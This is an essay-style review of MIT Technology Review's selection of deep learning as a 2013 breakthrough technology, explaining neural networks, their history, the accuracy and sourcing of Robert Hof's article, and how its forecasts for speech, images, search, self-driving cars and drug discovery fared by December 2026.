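# MIT Technology Review's choice of deep learning as a breakthrough technology of 2013

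## The magazine's yearly list and the state of neural networks before April 2013

On 23 April 2013 *MIT Technology Review*, a magazine owned by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, put deep learning on its yearly list of ten breakthrough technologies. Deep learning trains a computer program to recognise patterns, such as the objects in a photograph or the words in a recording, by adjusting the program on many examples until its answers are right. According to the summary line at the head of Robert D. Hof's article for the magazine, *Deep Learning* (April 2013), "massive amounts of computational power" had enabled machines to recognise objects and translate speech in real time, and artificial intelligence was "finally getting smart."

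Deep learning looks like a good choice in hindsight. How much credit the magazine deserves for it depends on what it claimed by listing a technology, and on how much an attentive reader could already have known about deep learning.

### How the editors picked the ten

The list began in the January 2001 issue, when the magazine was called *Technology Review*. Fried (2000), in *Plastic chips, brain machines*, reported the first ten picks for the news site CNET. They included brain-machine interfaces, natural-language processing, robot design and fields few readers had heard of, such as microfluidics. For years the magazine called its picks "emerging" technologies, but in 2013 it changed the word to "breakthrough." Jason Pontin, the publisher and editor in chief, explained in MIT Technology Review's *On 10 Breakthrough Technologies* (2013) that "emerging" was jargon from universities and their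 startups and "didn't mean much to most of our readers."

"Breakthrough" sounds like a bigger claim than the word it replaced, but MIT Technology Review's *The 10 Breakthrough Technologies of 2013* (2013) defines it modestly, as "an advance that gives people powerful new ways to use technology." That definition is broad enough to include a good watch, and one was on the list that year.

Pontin said the list of ten technologies was "entirely subjective" and, unlike the magazine's list of 35 innovators under 35, had no nomination process or panel of judges. The editors drew their picks from the magazine's reporting over the previous year. They looked first for hard problems and insisted on "some plausible path to widespread use," though a pick could be at any stage from laboratory research to a product on sale. They also wanted the ten to cover the magazine's whole range, from computing to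 energy, medicine and materials, so the list was not meant to name the ten likeliest technologies regardless of field.

*MIT Technology Review's 10 Breakthrough Technologies of 2013* (Hines, 2013) reproduced all ten entries with their summary lines. Besides deep learning, the list included ultra-efficient solar power, big data from cheap phones, temporary social media (messages that delete themselves), smart watches, memory implants, a factory robot named Baxter, additive manufacturing (3-D printing, here of jet parts), prenatal DNA sequencing, and supergrids for direct-current power. The editors did not present deep learning as more important than the others. Pontin spent most of his letter on memory implants, his example of "the kind of technology we like," and did not mention deep learning.

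On the same day, the editors described the list in two ways that don't quite fit together. In their introduction, they called it the "10 most important technology milestones of the past year," a judgment about 2012 and early 2013 that a well-read editor could make by looking back. Pontin wrote in his letter that these were the ten technologies "we think most likely to change the world," which is a forecast and much harder to get right.

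It is also a loose forecast, since neither description gives a date or a probability. Earlier editions had given at least a rough time frame. David Rotman, then deputy editor, told Fried that the first list was looking for things that would begin to have a major impact "over the next five years." Technology Review's *10 Emerging Technologies That Will Change Your World* (2004) described the editors as "willing to bet" on their picks, "whether next year or next decade," which set no deadline. Technology Review's *The 10 Emerging Technologies of 2008* (2008) went back to "the next few years." By 2013 the list had no time frame, so a reader could see a pick succeed but could never say that it had finally failed.

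### What a neural network is

Deep learning is a kind of neural network, and a neural network is a program built from many simple units, or nodes, with connections between them. Each connection has a number attached, its weight. MIT News' *Explained* describes what a node does: it multiplies each incoming number by the weight of the connection it arrived on, adds up the products, and sends a signal onward only if the total passes a threshold. With inputs $x_1, x_2, \dots$, weights $w_1, w_2, \dots$ and threshold $t$, the node fires when

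$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots > t.$$

For example, a node might receive the brightness of two neighbouring dots in a photograph, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), with weights of +1 and −1 and a threshold of 0.5. If the first dot is bright and the second dark, the total is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the node fires. If both dots are equally bright, the total is zero and it does not fire. The node is therefore a crude edge detector. A node in a second layer can take its inputs from many such detectors and, with suitable weights, fire only at a corner, where a vertical edge meets a horizontal one. A third layer can combine corners and curves into something like an eye, and a later one can combine eyes, nose and mouth into a face. Every node still only multiplies and adds, but each layer works on patterns that the layer below has already found. The "deep" in deep learning refers only to the number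 of layers.

In a real network nobody chooses the weights by hand. They start out random and training adjusts them. In supervised learning the examples come with labels that people have attached ("dog," "teapot"), and the training program compares the network's output with the label. Call the average squared difference $D$. For every weight $w$ in the network, the program works out whether a small increase would make $D$ larger or smaller, and then moves the weight a little in the helpful direction:

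$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial D}{\partial w},$$

where $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. The efficient way of computing all those derivatives, working backwards from the output layer to the input, is called backpropagation. After enough examples the weights settle at values that no programmer would have thought to write down.

Unsupervised learning uses no labels. The network gets raw data, and training adjusts its weights to capture patterns that occur often, which in photographs are again edges and corners. This is practical because people have to spend time labelling data, while unlabelled pictures are nearly free.

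The press has usually compared neural networks to the brain, as their name suggests. But Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who worked on Google's networks, told the *New York Times* in 2012 that it was "a loose and frankly awful analogy" to say that a network's numbers correspond to synapses.

### Rises and falls, 1943 to 2006

The idea of neural networks is about as old as the electronic computer. Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and John Hopfield shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on them. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) traces the field from 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed a model of the neuron as a unit that sums weighted signals. In 1957 Frank Rosenblatt proposed the perceptron, a network for interpreting images in which training could adjust one layer of weights.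 The press exaggerated its abilities. *RcTorch* (2022), a paper on neural-network software, quotes the *New Yorker* calling the perceptron "the first serious rival to a human brain ever devised," and the *New York Times* reporting that the US Navy expected its machine to walk, talk and "be conscious of its own existence." In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on what perceptrons could not do, and funding dried up. Money and interest returned in the 1980s, when David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train networks with hidden layers between input and output. By the mid-1990s American banks were using such networks to read handwritten digits on checks. Around the turn of the century, according to MIT News, the field declined again as researchers moved to the support vector machine, a rival method with cleaner mathematics. In 2006 Hinton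 and colleagues found a way to train deep networks one layer at a time, and the current revival dates from about then.

Minsky and Papert's objection shows why a second layer is useful. The standard example is "one or the other but not both", where a node with two on-off inputs should fire when exactly one of them is on. To fire for either input alone, the node needs weights $w_1 > t$ and $w_2 > t$, where $t$ is its threshold. To not fire when both are off, it needs $t \geq 0$. But then $w_1 + w_2 > 2t \geq t$, so the node also fires when both are on, whatever the weights. Adding two nodes between the inputs and the output solves the problem. One fires if at least one input is on, the other fires only if both are, and the output node subtracts the second from the first. Researchers understood this, but in 1969 they lacked a good way to train the middle layer.

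Backpropagation, a method for training neural networks, worked badly on networks with many layers. Schmidhuber (2013), in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013*, credits a student, Sepp Hochreiter, with diagnosing the problem in 1991. The correction that reaches an early layer is a product of factors, roughly one for each layer it has passed through. If each factor is a half, about a thousandth of the correction remains after ten layers, and the early layers barely learn. If the factors are larger than one, the correction grows exponentially instead.

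Jürgen Schmidhuber, who leads a rival research group in Switzerland, also disputes who deserves the credit. He credits Seppo Linnainmaa with describing efficient backpropagation in 1970, and says his own laboratory was training deep networks with an unsupervised first stage in 1991, fifteen years before Hinton's method. Schmidhuber has a stake in the dispute and admits to being "obsessed with proper credit assignment." But the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences concedes part of his point, writing that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams "reinvented" a scheme that others had used on related problems.

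According to both accounts, very little of the basic theory was new in 2013. Schmidhuber describes the contest winners of the preceding years as adaptations of a method more than forty years old, and attributes a 2010 record in reading handwritten digits mainly to faster computing on graphics chips, the processors that draw the pictures in video games. The editors were therefore about right to classify deep learning under "attempts to rethink longstanding problems."

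### What the newspapers had already reported

The *New York Times* reported on deep learning ten months before the magazine published its list. *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000* (Markoff, 2012), which ran on the front of the business section on 25 June 2012, described a Google network that had learned to pick out cats from unlabelled YouTube images. Markoff used the term "deep learning" and quoted Yann LeCun of New York University calling it the "hottest thing in the speech recognition field these days."

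*MIT Technology Review* had covered the cat experiment in "Self-Taught Software," and then Google's use of such networks for speech recognition in *Google Puts Its Virtual Brain Technology to Work*. The second report was out by 20 October 2012, when a blog post, *Google Brain Technology Addresses Artificial Intelligence* (2012), summarised it. This coverage fits Pontin's description of how the list came together.

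*Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs* (Markoff, 2012) followed on 23 November 2012. It ran on the front page of the *Times*, according to *LeCun Cited in NYT Article on Machine Learning* (2012), published by IPAM, a mathematics institute at the University of California, Los Angeles, that had held a summer school on deep learning that year. One of Markoff's examples was a 2011 contest to recognise German traffic signs. A program from Schmidhuber's laboratory got 99.46 percent right, against 98.84 percent for the average human participant and 99.22 percent for the best. It therefore made about half as many errors as the average participant and about a third fewer than the best. The task was narrow, but the program had beaten every human participant almost two years before the magazine chose deep learning as a breakthrough technology.

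In his November report, Markoff also recalled the earlier cycles, warning of "outbursts of misplaced enthusiasm followed by equally striking declines" and describing the "A.I. winter" that followed the collapse of a wave of startups in the 1980s. In the two *Times* reports, Ng and Hinton disagreed about what would happen next. In June, Ng thought it would be fantastic if running the existing algorithms at larger scale were enough, but said, "my gut feeling is that we still don't quite have the right algorithm yet." In November, Hinton said that the approach "scales beautifully" and would keep improving as long as people built larger and faster networks. His forecast, which appeared on the front page five months before the magazine's list, was bolder and more testable than anything in the editors' presentation of the list.

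Near the start of the magazine's article, Hof lists four results from 2012: Google's image recognition, Google's better speech recognition on Android phones, a Microsoft demonstration of live translation, and a drug-discovery contest run by Merck. Three of them also appear in Markoff's November report, and the fourth appears in the magazine's own October report.

Still, the magazine's list was not late, though it came five months after a front-page story. In *Deep Learning*, a critical review of the field written in January 2018, Marcus (2018) recalls that neither the term nor the approach was popular "just over five years ago," before a 2012 paper by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton on recognising photographs. That puts the change in the second half of 2012. Specialists had more time to notice, since by Schmidhuber's count deep networks won their first international contests in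 2009. For general readers, though, the magazine was only a few months behind the first big newspaper stories and well ahead of common knowledge. It also had commercial evidence that Markoff could not have had in November, because Google bought Hinton's startup in March 2013.

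## What the article reported and whom it relied on

Most of Hof's evidence had already appeared in the newspapers, so his contribution was to explain it. The four results he cited from 2012 were real, and his figures for three of them agree with the researchers' own reports. He got Google's image-recognition result partly wrong, attributing the score to unlabelled pictures when it also required millions of labelled ones. He also favoured unlabelled data in his history of the field, and he left out the most important result of the year, which didn't use any unlabelled data.

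### Google's YouTube network

Hof wrote that Google had shown a network images from 10 million YouTube videos, and that the network then categorised objects in "the YouTube images" correctly 16 percent of the time, with 22,000 categories to choose from. That was 70 percent better than earlier methods.

He had conflated two experiments. In the YouTube experiment, described in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011), Le, Ranzato and colleagues took one frame from each video. They trained a network with a billion connections on these unlabelled frames for three days, using 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores. The network had to turn each frame into a set of signals, with only a few strong at once, and then rebuild the frame from them. Training reduced the difference between the frame and the copy, which pushed the nodes to respond to common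 patterns.

The researchers then searched for single nodes that responded to particular things. The famous cat node told cat faces from other pictures with 74.8 percent accuracy, while a program that always answered "no cat" would have scored 64.8 percent. The best face node reached 81.7 percent on a test with the same proportions. When the researchers removed every training image in which a standard program found a face, that figure fell to 72.5 percent, so the node had learned from the faces in the videos.

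The 16 percent figure was a score on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Le and colleagues took a network already trained on unlabelled images, added an output for each category, and retrained the whole network with labels on half of ImageNet's 14 million pictures. It correctly classified 15.8 percent of the other half. Hof wrote that the system identified objects "even though no humans had ever defined or labeled them." This is true of the cat node, but the score he said had "stunned some AI experts" depended on about seven million labelled pictures.

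As a control, the researchers also trained the same network with labels only, on two versions of ImageNet:

| Share of pictures correctly categorised | 10,000 categories | 22,000 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method | 16.7% | 9.3% |
| Google's network, labels only | 16.1% | 13.6% |
| Google's network, unlabelled images first | 19.2% | 15.8% |

With 22,000 categories, the network achieved about two-thirds of its improvement over the earlier method without training on unlabelled images. With 10,000, it beat the earlier method only when it had trained on unlabelled images first. Unlabelled data therefore helped, but much less than a reader of the article would have thought. In Google's own, more careful announcement, *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I*, Dean and Ng (2012) wrote that they had used unlabelled data "to augment a much more limited set of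 labeled data."

### Speech recognition and the Merck contest

Researchers usually score speech recognition by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. Hof reported that errors on Android phones fell "by up to 25 percent" after Google put a neural network into its speech system in July 2012. Vanhoucke (2012), in *Speech Recognition and Deep Learning*, had announced a drop of "over 20%" for Google. The most detailed figures are in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012), a review by researchers from Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM. Google's old system had a word error rate of 16.0 percent and the network had 12.3 percent, which is 23 percent fewer errors. Combining the two systems lowered the rate to 11.8 percent, or 26 percent fewer errors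 than the old system, so Hof's figure was fair.

The gains varied a lot by task. On recorded telephone conversations, a network cut the word error rate by about a third, from 27.4 to 18.5 percent. On YouTube audio, Google's network only lowered it from 52.3 to 47.6 percent.

Hof's other speech result came from a lecture that Rick Rashid, Microsoft's chief research officer, gave in Tianjin, China, on 25 October 2012. Software transcribed Rashid's English, translated it into Chinese and spoke the translation in an imitation of his voice. Hof gave the transcription error rate as 7 percent. But Rashid, in *Microsoft Research shows a promising new breakthrough in speech translation technology*, put the new rate at one word in seven or eight, or 12 to 14 percent, down from one in four or five. According to slides from Microsoft Research (2013), the company had cut errors from about 23 percent to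 under 15 percent in general, "and under 7% for Rick's demo." Hof's figure was therefore correct for the lecture, but about half the system's error rate on ordinary speech.

A lecture by one practised speaker is an easy case. *Speech-to-speech translation*, a post on the linguists' blog Language Log, warned "strongly against taking demos at face value," because companies script and rehearse them. Its author had started work on a similar English–Spanish demonstration at Bell Labs around 1990, and called Microsoft's version an evolutionary step. Rashid said that deep learning improved the transcription, while the translation relied on statistical methods that Microsoft already used for web pages.

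The fourth result was the contest that the drug company Merck sponsored in 2012. Entrants had to predict molecules' activity against biological targets from descriptions of their chemical structure. Markoff had reported that Hinton's students entered at the last minute and built in no knowledge of how molecules bind. Neural networks usually needed very large data sets, and this one was fairly small. Anthony Goldbloom, chief executive of Kaggle, which ran the contest, told Markoff that nobody would have expected deep learning to win on such data. According to *Multi-task Neural Networks for QSAR Predictions* (2014), the winning team's accuracy was about 15 percent better than that of Merck's internal method. All the entrants had the same data and molecular descriptions, so the team could not have won through better chemistry data.

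The 15 percent is the improvement over Merck's method, not the lead over the runner-up, and much work remains between a better prediction and a drug. Hof called drug discovery a field where few had expected deep learning to make an impact. He was right about expectations in 2012, but neural networks weren't new to the field. Ma, Sheridan and colleagues, in *Deep Neural Nets as a Method for Quantitative Structure−Activity Relationships*, recalled that chemists had used them widely in the 1990s, then dropped them because they were slow and hard to train.

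### Layer-by-layer pretraining

Hof explained the recent progress partly by faster computers and partly by a method that Hinton developed in 2006. Layer-by-layer pretraining gets around the fading corrections that Hochreiter had diagnosed, by giving each layer useful weights before backpropagation begins. Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, treated each layer as a small network of its own, with "visible" units that hold the data and "hidden" units that respond to patterns in it. In the version that speech researchers were using by 2012, training goes as follows:

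1. Set the visible units to a training example and compute which hidden units switch on.
2. Run the connections backwards, so that the hidden units produce a reconstruction of the example. Then compute the hidden units again from the reconstruction.
3. Change each weight to make the reconstruction more like the example.
4. After many examples, freeze the layer and use its hidden units as the data for the next layer, starting again from step 1.
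5. Once every layer has its weights, add an output layer and train the whole network with backpropagation on labelled examples.

The rule in step 3, for the weight between visible unit $i$ and hidden unit $j$, is

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \varepsilon\left(\langle v_i h_j\rangle_{\text{data}} - \langle v_i h_j\rangle_{\text{reconstruction}}\right),$$

where $v_i$ and $h_j$ are 1 for a unit that is on and 0 for one that is off, the angle brackets mean an average over examples, and $\varepsilon$ sets the size of the step. Suppose the two units are on together in 60 percent of the examples but only 40 percent of the reconstructions. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the weight rises by $0.1 \times (0.6 - 0.4) = 0.02$, and the units become a little more likely to switch on together next time. The weight stops changing when the two percentages match.

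Hof described steps 1 to 4 well for a general reader. He left out step 5, so in his account a stack of layers learns to recognise objects without labelled examples.

In 2006 the advantage of pretraining was small. Hinton, Osindero and Teh's network made 1.25 percent errors on a standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits, against 1.4 percent for a support vector machine and 1.5 percent for the best networks trained by backpropagation alone and not tailored to the task. By the time Hof wrote, researchers were finding that they could often do without pretraining. In their 2012 review, Hinton and colleagues reported that it reduced word error on the telephone conversations by less than one percentage point. In a test on spoken web searches, researchers added 24 hours of recordings to their original 24. When they used the extra recordings only for pretraining, without labels, the share of sentences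 the network got right rose from 69.6 to 69.8 percent. With labels, the same recordings raised it to 71.7 percent.

Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury (2013), in *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition*, went further and called this kind of pretraining "unnecessary when there is a very large amount of labeled training data." They wrote that its main effect in such cases was to give the starting weights about the right scale, which could be done more simply. They still credited pretraining with setting off the breakthrough in speech. So Hof was right about how the revival began, but in the same year Hinton himself was telling specialists that large networks no longer needed pretraining.

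### The ImageNet contest that Hof left out

In October 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton won the annual ImageNet contest with a network now called AlexNet. Entrants trained their programs on 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. An answer counted as wrong only if the right category was missing from the program's five best guesses. AlexNet's error rate was 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

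AlexNet was trained only on labelled pictures, though its makers expected that a first stage of training on unlabelled ones would have helped. Training took five or six days on two graphics cards, whereas Google had used 1,000 machines. AlexNet had about 60 million weights, compared with a billion in Google's network. One reason is that AlexNet was a convolutional network, which applies the same small detector at every position in a picture and so has to learn what an edge looks like only once. Le and colleagues had given each position its own weights, hoping that their network would learn to cope with more kinds of variation.

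Hof wrote that the accuracy of Google's network rose "above 50 percent" when it had only 1,000 categories to choose from. AlexNet's first guess was right about 60 percent of the time over the contest's 1,000 categories. This is the closest comparison between the two networks, and it is rough because the test pictures may have differed, but it suggests that AlexNet, the smaller network, was at least as good.

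Oddly, Hof didn't mention AlexNet, even though he reported that Google had bought Hinton's startup in March 2013. Hinton had founded the startup with Krizhevsky and Sutskever. In a later MIT Technology Review profile, *Ilya Sutskever, 29*, Sutskever said they had started it "to keep applying this approach to different problems." Markoff had also left AlexNet out of his front-page report the previous November, a month after the contest.

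For the next several years, image recognition researchers mostly followed AlexNet in training convolutional networks on labelled pictures with graphics chips. Google later credited its progress in recognising images to convolutional networks. Learning from unlabelled data came back with language models, especially from 2018. A language model is trained to predict the next word in ordinary text, and since the text already contains that word, nobody has to label anything. Developers then train the model further on examples or ratings from people. Hinton used the same order in 2006, with unlabelled data first and human guidance afterwards, although all the layers now learn together. Hof's emphasis on unlabelled data was therefore a poor guide to the five years after his article, but a better guide to later work.

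### The people Hof quoted

Hof opened with a meeting in July 2012 between Larry Page, Google's chief executive, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who wanted to start a company to build a truly intelligent computer. Page persuaded Kurzweil to join Google instead, as a director of engineering. Two more of Hof's sources worked for Google. Jeff Dean had helped lead the YouTube project and develop the software that spread its training over many machines. Hinton had sold his startup to Google a month before the article appeared, and would divide his time between the company and the University of Toronto.

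Peter Lee, who told Hof that deep learning had "reignited some of the grand challenges in artificial intelligence," headed Microsoft Research USA. Dileep George had cofounded Vicarious, a machine-learning startup. Jeff Hawkins, the only critic Hof named, had founded Palm Computing and now ran Numenta, a company developing a rival method based on a theory of the brain. George had helped Hawkins found Numenta before leaving for Vicarious.

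Everyone Hof quoted had a financial or professional stake in some form of machine learning. This doesn't make them wrong, and in 2013 most of the people who knew the most about large networks worked at these companies. But he quoted no academic without a company to promote. Two obvious choices would have been LeCun, whom Markoff had quoted twice the year before, and Schmidhuber, who would have disputed the history. The article's evidence also matches its sources, since two of the four results were Google's, one was Microsoft's and one was Hinton's.

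### The dispute over limits

Hawkins told Hof that deep learning failed to account for time. Brains process streams of sensation, he said, and when someone watches a video of a cat doing something funny, the motion matters, not a series of stills. He also objected to Google's faith in data, saying, "Google's attitude is: lots of data makes up for everything."

Hawkins's complaint about time was accurate for the YouTube network, which received only one frame from each video. It was partly accurate for the speech systems. Google's network processed eleven short slices of sound at once, and an older statistical method, the hidden Markov model, worked out how the sounds followed one another. Hawkins was right that sequences mattered, but he was wrong to think that learning from them would take a different kind of system. Deng and colleagues noted in 2013 that recurrent networks, which carry information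 forward from one moment to the next, had already outperformed every other method on a standard speech test. Language models have since learned a great deal from predicting what comes next in a sequence.

Hawkins's broader worry, that deep learning ignored the brain's biology, seemed more serious because Hof had introduced deep learning as an attempt to imitate how layers of cells behave in the neocortex, the outer part of the brain. If that were the goal, leaving out most of the biology would be a failure, though engineers who only want fewer errors can ignore the omission. Language Log had already objected when Rashid made the same comparison, on the grounds that nothing known about the brain connected it to these particular learning methods.

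Hof set Hinton's view against Hawkins's, quoting Hinton as saying, "You need lots of computational resources to make the ideas work at all." His claim is about what deep learning requires and doesn't answer the objection about time. George went further, estimating that at least 80 percent of recent advances in AI were due to more computing power, but Hof didn't say how George arrived at the number. Some observers also credited computing power for the YouTube result. Educating Silicon's 2012 blog post *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google* attributed it to "throwing more computation at the problem."

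The YouTube paper contains some evidence against so large a share. Le and colleagues gave simpler networks the same 1,000 machines for the same three days, and the best of these reached 72.3 percent on the face test, compared with 81.7 percent for their own design. With computing power held equal, the design accounted for more than half of the gain over always answering "no face." AlexNet, which used two graphics cards, also suggests a smaller share. A percentage is hard to interpret here anyway, because the effect of each cause depends on the others. A bigger computer is of little use without enough training data, and more data is of little use without a computer that can process it. Vanhoucke attributed the change in speech recognition after a "20-year dry-spell" to larger databases, faster computers and a better understanding of how to scale up the algorithms. Hinton's weaker claim has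 held up better than George's number. Dean's slides from a few years later, *Large-Scale Deep Learning for Intelligent Computer Systems*, still listed more data, bigger models and more computation as the things that improved results, and added that better algorithms helped too.

Hof did not mention the best-known criticism of the time, a November 2012 *New Yorker* article by Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University. Marcus accepted that deep learning was important work but thought it only one part of building an intelligent machine. He compared Hinton's achievement to building a better ladder, which doesn't necessarily get you to the moon. He argued that such networks had no way to represent causes, such as the link between a disease and its symptoms, would struggle with abstract ideas like "sibling," and had no obvious way to make logical inferences.

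This objection was sharper than Hawkins's because researchers could test for the abilities it named. It also fairly described the networks of 2012, which did little more than sort pictures and sounds into categories. But it has proved a poor forecast. Large language models can handle family relationships, explain symptoms and carry out long chains of logical inference, although they still make mistakes that a careful person would not. Marcus can fairly reply that these systems contain ideas nobody had in 2012, and that many also use search or outside tools. They are still deep networks, though, and most of their abilities come from training.

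## What the article forecast and how it turned out by December 2026

Hof also made forecasts, mostly in a closing section headed "What's Next," and they have held up better than Marcus's. They were also much safer, because none has a date or a number and most contain a "could," a "might" or a "likely," so one working example is almost enough to make them true. A stricter test is whether people were using the application by December 2026, and whether deep learning was doing the job that Hof or his source had in mind. Phrases like "much better" and "vast improvements" are too vague for a more precise test.

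The broadest claims can't be scored at all. Hof wrote that machine intelligence was "starting to transform everything from communications and computing to medicine, manufacturing, and transportation." That is a statement about 2013, and it was fair for phones and early for medicine. The named applications are more useful:

| Forecast | Made by | Position in December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
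| English data will speed up speech recognition in other languages | Dean | One system covers over 1,600 languages | Right, by a broader method |
| Better image search | Hof | In everyday use | Right |
| Better search and advertising | Hof | Deep learning in Google Search since 2015 | Right, size unknown |
| Much better self-driving cars | Hof | Driverless taxis in 15 US cities | Right, but cameras are only part of it |
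| Drug discovery | Hof | Common in research, no approved drug | Half right |
| Machine vision for inspection and robots | Lee | In commercial use | Right |
| Personal sensors that predict illness | Lee | Watches flag existing conditions | Partly right |
| City sensors that predict traffic jams | Lee | Prediction works, mostly from phones | Right about the prediction |
| Computers that understand and speak natural language | Kurzweil | In everyday use | Right about the goal, wrong about the method |

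Hof also cautioned that much work remained and that thinking machines were still far off. Whether he was right depends on what happened with language, so these cautions come last.

### Speech, images and translation

Speech recognition had caught up with people on one standard test by 2016. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported that professional transcribers of recorded telephone calls had an error rate of 5.9 percent when strangers discussed a set topic and 11.3 percent when friends and relatives talked freely. Microsoft's system matched both rates. Four years earlier, a good network had an error rate of 18.5 percent on similar calls. But the human rate depends on how much care the transcribers take, and other researchers got it down to 5.1 percent by using several transcribers and a more thorough procedure. Microsoft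 announced in 2017 that its system had reached that rate too.

*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 current systems. As of 27 March 2026, the lowest average word error rate was 5.42 percent on short English recordings and 7.32 percent on recordings longer than 30 seconds. These tests include business meetings and earnings calls, so they are harder than they may look. The best system averaged 2.67 percent across German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese, but those tests use recordings of people reading aloud.

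Dean told Hof that models could use data on the sounds of English to learn other languages faster. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta system that transcribes more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no earlier system had covered. The researchers first trained a network of up to seven billion weights on unlabelled speech in many languages, so that it learned patterns common to human voices, and then trained it on transcribed recordings. One version of the system can add a language without retraining, using a handful of transcribed recordings from a speaker as examples. The results are worse than for a fully trained language but still somewhat useful.

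Training on some languages does improve recognition of others, as Dean expected, but the gains came from using hundreds of languages at once and from unlabelled audio. Covering more languages can also make a model less accurate in English. Srivastav and colleagues found that Meta's largest model had an error rate of 8.14 percent on short English recordings, well behind the leading models. When the chip company NVIDIA extended one of its models from four languages to 25, its English error rate rose from 6.50 to 7.15 percent. Most of the world's 7,000 or so languages still have no speech recognition.

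The forecast about image search came true almost at once. In May 2013, a month after the article, Google began letting people search their own photographs for things like "sunset" without having tagged them. It used the same type of network as AlexNet. In the ImageNet contest, the winning error rate fell from AlexNet's 15.3 percent to 3.6 percent in 2015, when a network from Microsoft Research won. A person who had practised the task had an error rate of about 5 percent, though the comparison is a little unfair to the person because the 1,000 categories include over a hundred breeds of dog. By May 2025 Google was reporting more than 1.5 billion monthly users of Lens, which lets people search with a picture instead of words.

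Hof's list of prospects left out translation, which became one of the largest improvements of the first few years. The article's summary line treated speech translation as something machines could already do, although Rashid's demonstration had relied on older statistical methods to translate. Two years later, Sutskever told MIT Technology Review that deep learning should beat existing translation technology "by a good margin." His forecast proved correct by November 2016, when Google had replaced its phrase-by-phrase system with a neural network and its researchers reported about 60 percent fewer translation errors on several major language pairs. *The Great A.I. Awakening* (Lewis-Kraus, 2016) begins with a Tokyo professor noticing that month that people online were talking about a change in Google Translate. By 2025, Keren and colleagues were also training their speech models to translate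 a recording directly into text in another language.

### Search, advertising and self-driving cars

Hof thought that technology that was better at recognising what people wanted could bring "vast improvements" in search and advertising. Google's *How AI powers great search results* dates the first deep learning system in Search, RankBrain, to 2015. Fortune (2016) reported that by November 2016 Google's researchers had created more than 1,000 deep learning projects, for products including YouTube, translation and photos.

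It is harder to say how vast the improvement was. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) puts revenue from search and related services at $63.35 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 12 percent from a year earlier and about half of the total for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI was driving growth in the number of searches, which was the fastest in five years. Pichai has an incentive to credit AI because Alphabet has spent heavily on it. Revenue also depends on ad prices and the economy. The forecast was right, but these figures can't show how much of the business is due to deep learning.

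Hof wrote that better image recognition would likely make Google's self-driving cars "much better." In 2013 these were test vehicles with a person ready to take the wheel. The project is now Waymo, an Alphabet company that carries paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Hong (2026) reported in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* that Waymo operated in 15 US cities in October 2026. That month Waymo announced in *From the road* (2026) that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could hail a ride.

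The best figures come from California's regulator. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, used them to count 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, 50 percent more than a year before. Over the third quarter Waymo reported 6.0 collisions per million miles, counting even the slightest contact, the lowest rate in the seven quarters of comparable data. But Waymo's cars stayed off freeways for more than two months that summer, remote staff helped a car about four times per hundred rides, and 47.9 percent of the miles had no passenger aboard. It also isn't clearly a good business yet, since Alphabet's division for Waymo and several smaller ventures lost $2.05 billion in the quarter on revenue of $372 million.

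None of this was possible in 2013, so the cars are much better. It is less certain how much of the improvement came from image recognition, the only one of several causes that Hof picked. Waymo's cars also measure distances with lasers and radar and carry detailed maps, and deep learning now helps them predict what other drivers will do as well as recognise them.

### Drug discovery

Hof was fairly confident that deep learning would benefit drug discovery in "the nearer term," and it has benefited the research. In November 2020 AlphaFold 2, a deep learning system from Google DeepMind, predicted the shapes of many proteins in a blind contest about as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them. Two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. *Deep learning in drug discovery* (Askr, Elgeldawi and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 300 articles and found researchers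 using deep learning at every stage of drug development.

Patients have seen much less of it. As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had fully approved no drug discovered or designed by AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis treatment owned by the Japanese company Takeda. Gardner (2026), in *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test*, reported that it beat a rival already on sale. Pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) gives mid-March 2027 as the expected date of the FDA's decision. Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug is debatable, because Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, and nobody has settled how much AI must be involved for a drug to qualify.

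Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, says it is still an open question how well these drugs perform overall. Few have reached human trials. Those that have tend to do better than other drugs in phase 1, which mainly tests safety and dose, but the advantage may not last. The company Verge Genomics used AI to identify a treatment for the nerve disease ALS, but it failed to get beyond an early trial.

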